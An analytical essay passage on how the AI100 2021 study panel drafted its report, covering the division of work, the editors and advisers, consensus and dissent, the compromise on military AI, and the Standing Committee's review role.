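Littman's 2021 panel started with a list of questions, whereas the first panel, in 2016, on which Shah had served, chose its own topics. The first panel also met twice in person, which the 2021 panel never did because of the pandemic.

### How the 2016 panel wrote its report

Grosz and Stone describe the first panel's method in their 2018 article. With no precedent to follow and little time, the members began with online brainstorming sessions and gradually settled on the areas of city life that AI seemed most likely to affect. In February 2016 they met at AAAI's annual conference and spent a full day drafting sections. They revised the drafts repeatedly to make them readable for the general public. In July they met again, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), to choose the report's main messages, which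 appear in its margins.

The article places this last meeting at IJCAI 2017, which must be a mistake, because the report came out on 1 September 2016. The month also matches IJCAI 2016, which met in New York in July, whereas IJCAI 2017 met in Melbourne in August.

Choosing the main messages was a useful test of agreement, because the members had to decide together what their report was mainly about. The 2021 report also has highlighted passages in its margins, including the warning about benchmarks. The acknowledgments don't record who chose these passages, and the panel had no final in-person meeting to debate them.

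### Dividing the work in 2021

By January 2021 the report was under way and due late that year, according to AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021). The article covers a conference discussion about the 2019 workshops and the value of the whole project. The participants were three Standing Committee members (Altman, Gray and Stone) and three workshop organisers (Arnold, Himmelreich and Robinson), none of them from Littman's panel.

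The panel seems to have divided the writing by question, which the fixed list made easy, with one member leading each answer. The clearest evidence is that Hadfield led SQ3. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that the answer reflected a move away from simply meeting performance benchmarks and towards cooperation with people and normativity. But the answer also covers robot football, the International Mathematical Olympiad and a proposed "AI Scientist" able to make Nobel-level discoveries. The "AI Scientist" proposal comes from a paper by Kitano, so he or someone who knew his work probably contributed, and leading an answer apparently involved coordinating it as well as writing.

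AI100's report has other signs of separate drafting. The answers to SQ2 and SQ3 both put the training data of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, at more than one trillion words. OpenAI's paper on the model gives 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Either one drafter copied the figure from another or the same person supplied it twice, and no one who commented on the text caught it.

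The answers are full of cross-references, so somebody must have read them as a single document. For example, the passage on healthcare in SQ2 refers readers to SQ9 for more on medical uses of AI and to SQ10 for more on bias.

The footnotes also show roughly when the writing ended. In SQ2, one footnote describes a Japanese draft framework for delivery robots as of May 2021, another links to a *Washington Post* article of 30 July on facial recognition in China, and a third links to an August article on a two-legged robot that ran five kilometres. The panel or its editors were therefore still changing the SQ2 answer less than seven weeks before publication.

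### Editors, advisers and coordinators

In the acknowledgments, AI100's panel thanks Hillary Rosner, a science journalist, for "writing and editorial support", which she gave with the help of Philip Higgs and Stephen Miller. The three may therefore have written some of the report's sentences without being named on the byline, which is common in reports for the general public. Jacqueline Tran and Altman coordinated the work of the panel and the committee.

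The 22 outside colleagues gave the panel "pointers or feedback or other insights". They included Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, and Leo Celi, an intensive-care physician who partly made up for the panel's lack of a practising doctor. The colleagues may have influenced the footnotes on hospital software, several of which give examples from Ontario, where one of them, Dan Lizotte, worked at Western University. The panel doesn't record what any of them advised, or whether they saw whole drafts.

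The 2021 panel could have recorded much more about how it worked, as a later panel did. In its report on AI research, AAAI (2025) describes monthly calls for the whole panel between summer 2024 and spring 2025, separate calls for each chapter team, and a full-day meeting of all members in January 2025. That panel chose its main topics itself and also surveyed the AAAI community, receiving 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from people who worked mainly in academia.

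The preface and acknowledgments of the 2021 report don't cover how often the panel met online, who drafted most of the answers, when the committee read them, or whether members voted on the final text. Littman discussed the report in an online seminar at Stanford HAI on 8 February 2023. The event page links to his slides, a recording and his written answers to audience questions.

### What the 17 members agreed to

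Saying that the panel agreed on the report could mean that every author endorsed every sentence, that they all accepted the report as a whole, or that they included their differing views without reconciling them.

Endorsing every sentence is a demanding standard. Governments come close to it when they approve the summaries of the United Nations' climate reports line by line. There is no sign that the 2021 panel tried anything similar, and such endorsement would have meant rather little because the report covers so many subjects. In SQ4, for example, the panel connects intelligence with the parieto-frontal cortex, a network of brain regions. Berger, a labour economist, probably had no independent opinion on that.

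The byline fits much better with the members having accepted the report as a whole. It lists Littman first, as chair, and the other 16 members alphabetically, without indicating who wrote what. By the usual convention in science, authors approve the final version and share responsibility for it, but they can rely on their colleagues for the parts outside their own field.

In the preface, AI100's committee writes that the panel's differing perspectives were "reconciled and juxtaposed". In other words, panelists with different views sometimes found wording they could all accept, and where they still disagreed, the text includes both views. The committee doesn't give examples, but the report contains some of each.

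The answer to SQ4 contains two clear examples of disagreements the panel left unresolved. On consciousness, the panel writes that some people see progress and others think the field is no further along than it was 46 years earlier. It also describes a dispute over whether accurate predictions that nobody can explain are better than less accurate ones with a clear logic behind them. The panel doesn't take a side in that dispute and expects future AI100 reports to explore it further. In both cases the panel presents the disagreement as one among researchers in general, so readers can't tell whether its own members were divided.

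The report's answers can also lead readers to different conclusions. In SQ3 the panel cites research showing that language models keep improving as developers add data and make the models larger. In its summary of SQ12 it lists model size among the limits that general methods are running into. Both can be true, because gains may continue while becoming too expensive to pursue. But SQ3 would have prepared readers better for the next five years than SQ12, and the panel gave little weight to the evidence for scaling that it cited there.

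The report's table of contents lists no dissenting opinions or separate statements, and the answers to SQ2, SQ3 and SQ4 don't name any member who disagreed. Members may still have disagreed, since a panel can leave out a disputed claim or soften it until nobody objects. The 2016 panel was more explicit about its agreement on at least one point, writing that its "consensus" was that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided.

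In the acknowledgments, the 2021 panel credits Stone with negotiating "clever solutions" to "not-uncommon" differences of opinion, though Littman told The Brown Daily Herald that there had been less conflict than expected. He also told Brown University that he had been "very pleasantly surprised" by how much the social scientists knew about AI. Their knowledge would have removed one common source of argument.

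Littman's aim for the report may also have helped. He told the Herald that he wanted a "time capsule" of what was on people's minds in 2021. Authors with that aim can record a dispute without settling it. This suits a longitudinal study but is less helpful to a government that wants advice.

### The test of military AI

The sharpest disagreement that Littman described to The Brown Daily Herald was about whether AI could be a beneficial military tool or should be banned. He said that outspoken advocates on both sides had found common ground, but he didn't name them. Walsh and Horowitz are the most likely candidates, given what they had published.

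The 2015 open letter that Walsh helped release called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It warned of an arms race in weapons that would be cheap to make and hard to keep from terrorists and dictators. But its signatories accepted that AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, and their definition of autonomous weapons excluded drones whose human operators make all targeting decisions.

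Horowitz focused on what human control should involve. In a 2015 primer on the subject, he and Paul Scharre, another specialist in military technology, proposed that people should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also wanted designers to test weapons properly and armed forces to train the people who operate them. In a 2016 essay on the ethics of robotic warfare, Horowitz distinguished autonomous munitions from larger platforms and from systems that would plan whole operations. These differences make a single ban harder to define, since an objection to one kind of weapon may not apply to another.

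Supporters and opponents of a ban both consider human control essential. They disagree on whether states should prohibit a class of weapons in advance or rely on rules for design, testing and use.

The joint text mostly keeps to claims that panel members with different views could accept. In a passage from SQ7 that the Herald quotes, the panel writes that greater use of AI by armed forces "appears inevitable in areas such as training, logistics and surveillance". It adds that governments will have to work hard to acquire the expertise to apply safety and reliability standards. A supporter of a weapons ban can accept both statements. The first predicts greater military use of AI without endorsing it, and its three examples are not weapons. The safety standards in the second would be useful with or without a ban.

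In its summary of SQ7, the panel reports that only Belgium had enacted laws on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The panel doesn't say in the summary whether other countries should do the same, or whether it favoured a ban.

The panel did take a position on another difficult subject, caring for people, concluding that AI should supplement caring relationships and not replace them. Littman's own opinion had changed over the previous few years. He had once been involved in a grant proposal for robots that would help people live at home for longer, and he told the Herald that he now saw the complexity of the issue much more clearly. Since the panel could agree on this contested question, its silence on a ban looks more like the result of a compromise than of general caution.

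Military AI also appears in answers where readers might not look for it. In SQ2, AI100's panel lists a simulated dogfight sponsored by the US Defense Department under "Games", next to StarCraft and poker. The same answer mentions that the creator of YOLO, a widely used object-detection system, stopped working on the technology partly because of its military applications. In SQ3, the panel notes that researchers can refuse to do military work, but a few lines later it describes national sovereignty as a widely shared value. The panel juxtaposes these points more than it reconciles them.

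The drawback of the careful wording was that the 2021 members could most easily agree on training, logistics and surveillance, while governments most needed advice on the uses that divided them, in which machines help decide whom to attack. By 2026, Smith reports, the next panel regarded military AI, previously a hypothetical matter, as "a transformative force in active conflicts".

### The committee as question-setter and reviewer

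The Standing Committee wrote the questions and recruited the panel to answer them, and its members then commented on the answers. The panel thanks them for detailed comments on "everything from tone to detailed word choices". The credits leave it slightly unclear who was responsible for the final text. AI100's website lists the report's authors as "AI100 Standing Committee and Study Panel", but the recommended citation names only the 17 panel members. The website may list the committee only because it wrote the preface.

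Comments on a draft's tone could compromise the panel's independence because they can also affect substance. For example, changing a "pressing" danger to a "possible" one makes it seem smaller. Authors may also find it difficult to refuse a request from the people who invited them.

Some committee members also had a personal connection to the material. In SQ3, the panel quotes Grosz's version of the Turing test twice and approves of its main idea. The section on robot football has a photograph of Stone taking a shot at a match in Sydney. Grosz is a leading researcher on communication between people and machines, and Stone has worked on robot football for decades, so the drafters could easily have chosen both without prompting. But no drafts or comments are public, so readers can't check this.

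Stone had the most delicate position because he had chaired the 2016 panel, whose report the new panel was reviewing, and he also resolved differences over the new text. The acknowledgments don't make clear whether he was mediating only between panel members, as an outsider, or between the panel and the committee, which he chaired.

There were still good reasons for the committee to review the draft. Its members included people from philosophy, anthropology and sociology, who could notice things that a computer scientist would miss. It was also the only body that would still be there for the next report, so it had reason to insist on answers that later panels could use. The panel believed that the comments had made the report clearer. In SQ4, it cites research showing that groups deliberate better when their norms encourage challenge and constructive criticism, which a good reviewer provides.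 The panel adds in the same answer that groups are most insightful when their members contribute independently and feel no pressure to conform, so whether the committee's comments helped or harmed depends on how free the panel felt to reject them.

The published text suggests that the panel felt reasonably free to express its own views. In its annotations to an earlier report led by Stone, it expressed stronger support for regulation. Stone, as committee chair, would probably not have allowed this if he had wanted to protect his earlier work.

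The arrangement continued in 2026, when committee members again commented on the draft. The United Nations' climate panel deals with similar doubts by publishing reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. AI100 could do this without changing who reviews the text, and readers could then see which comments a panel had accepted or rejected.
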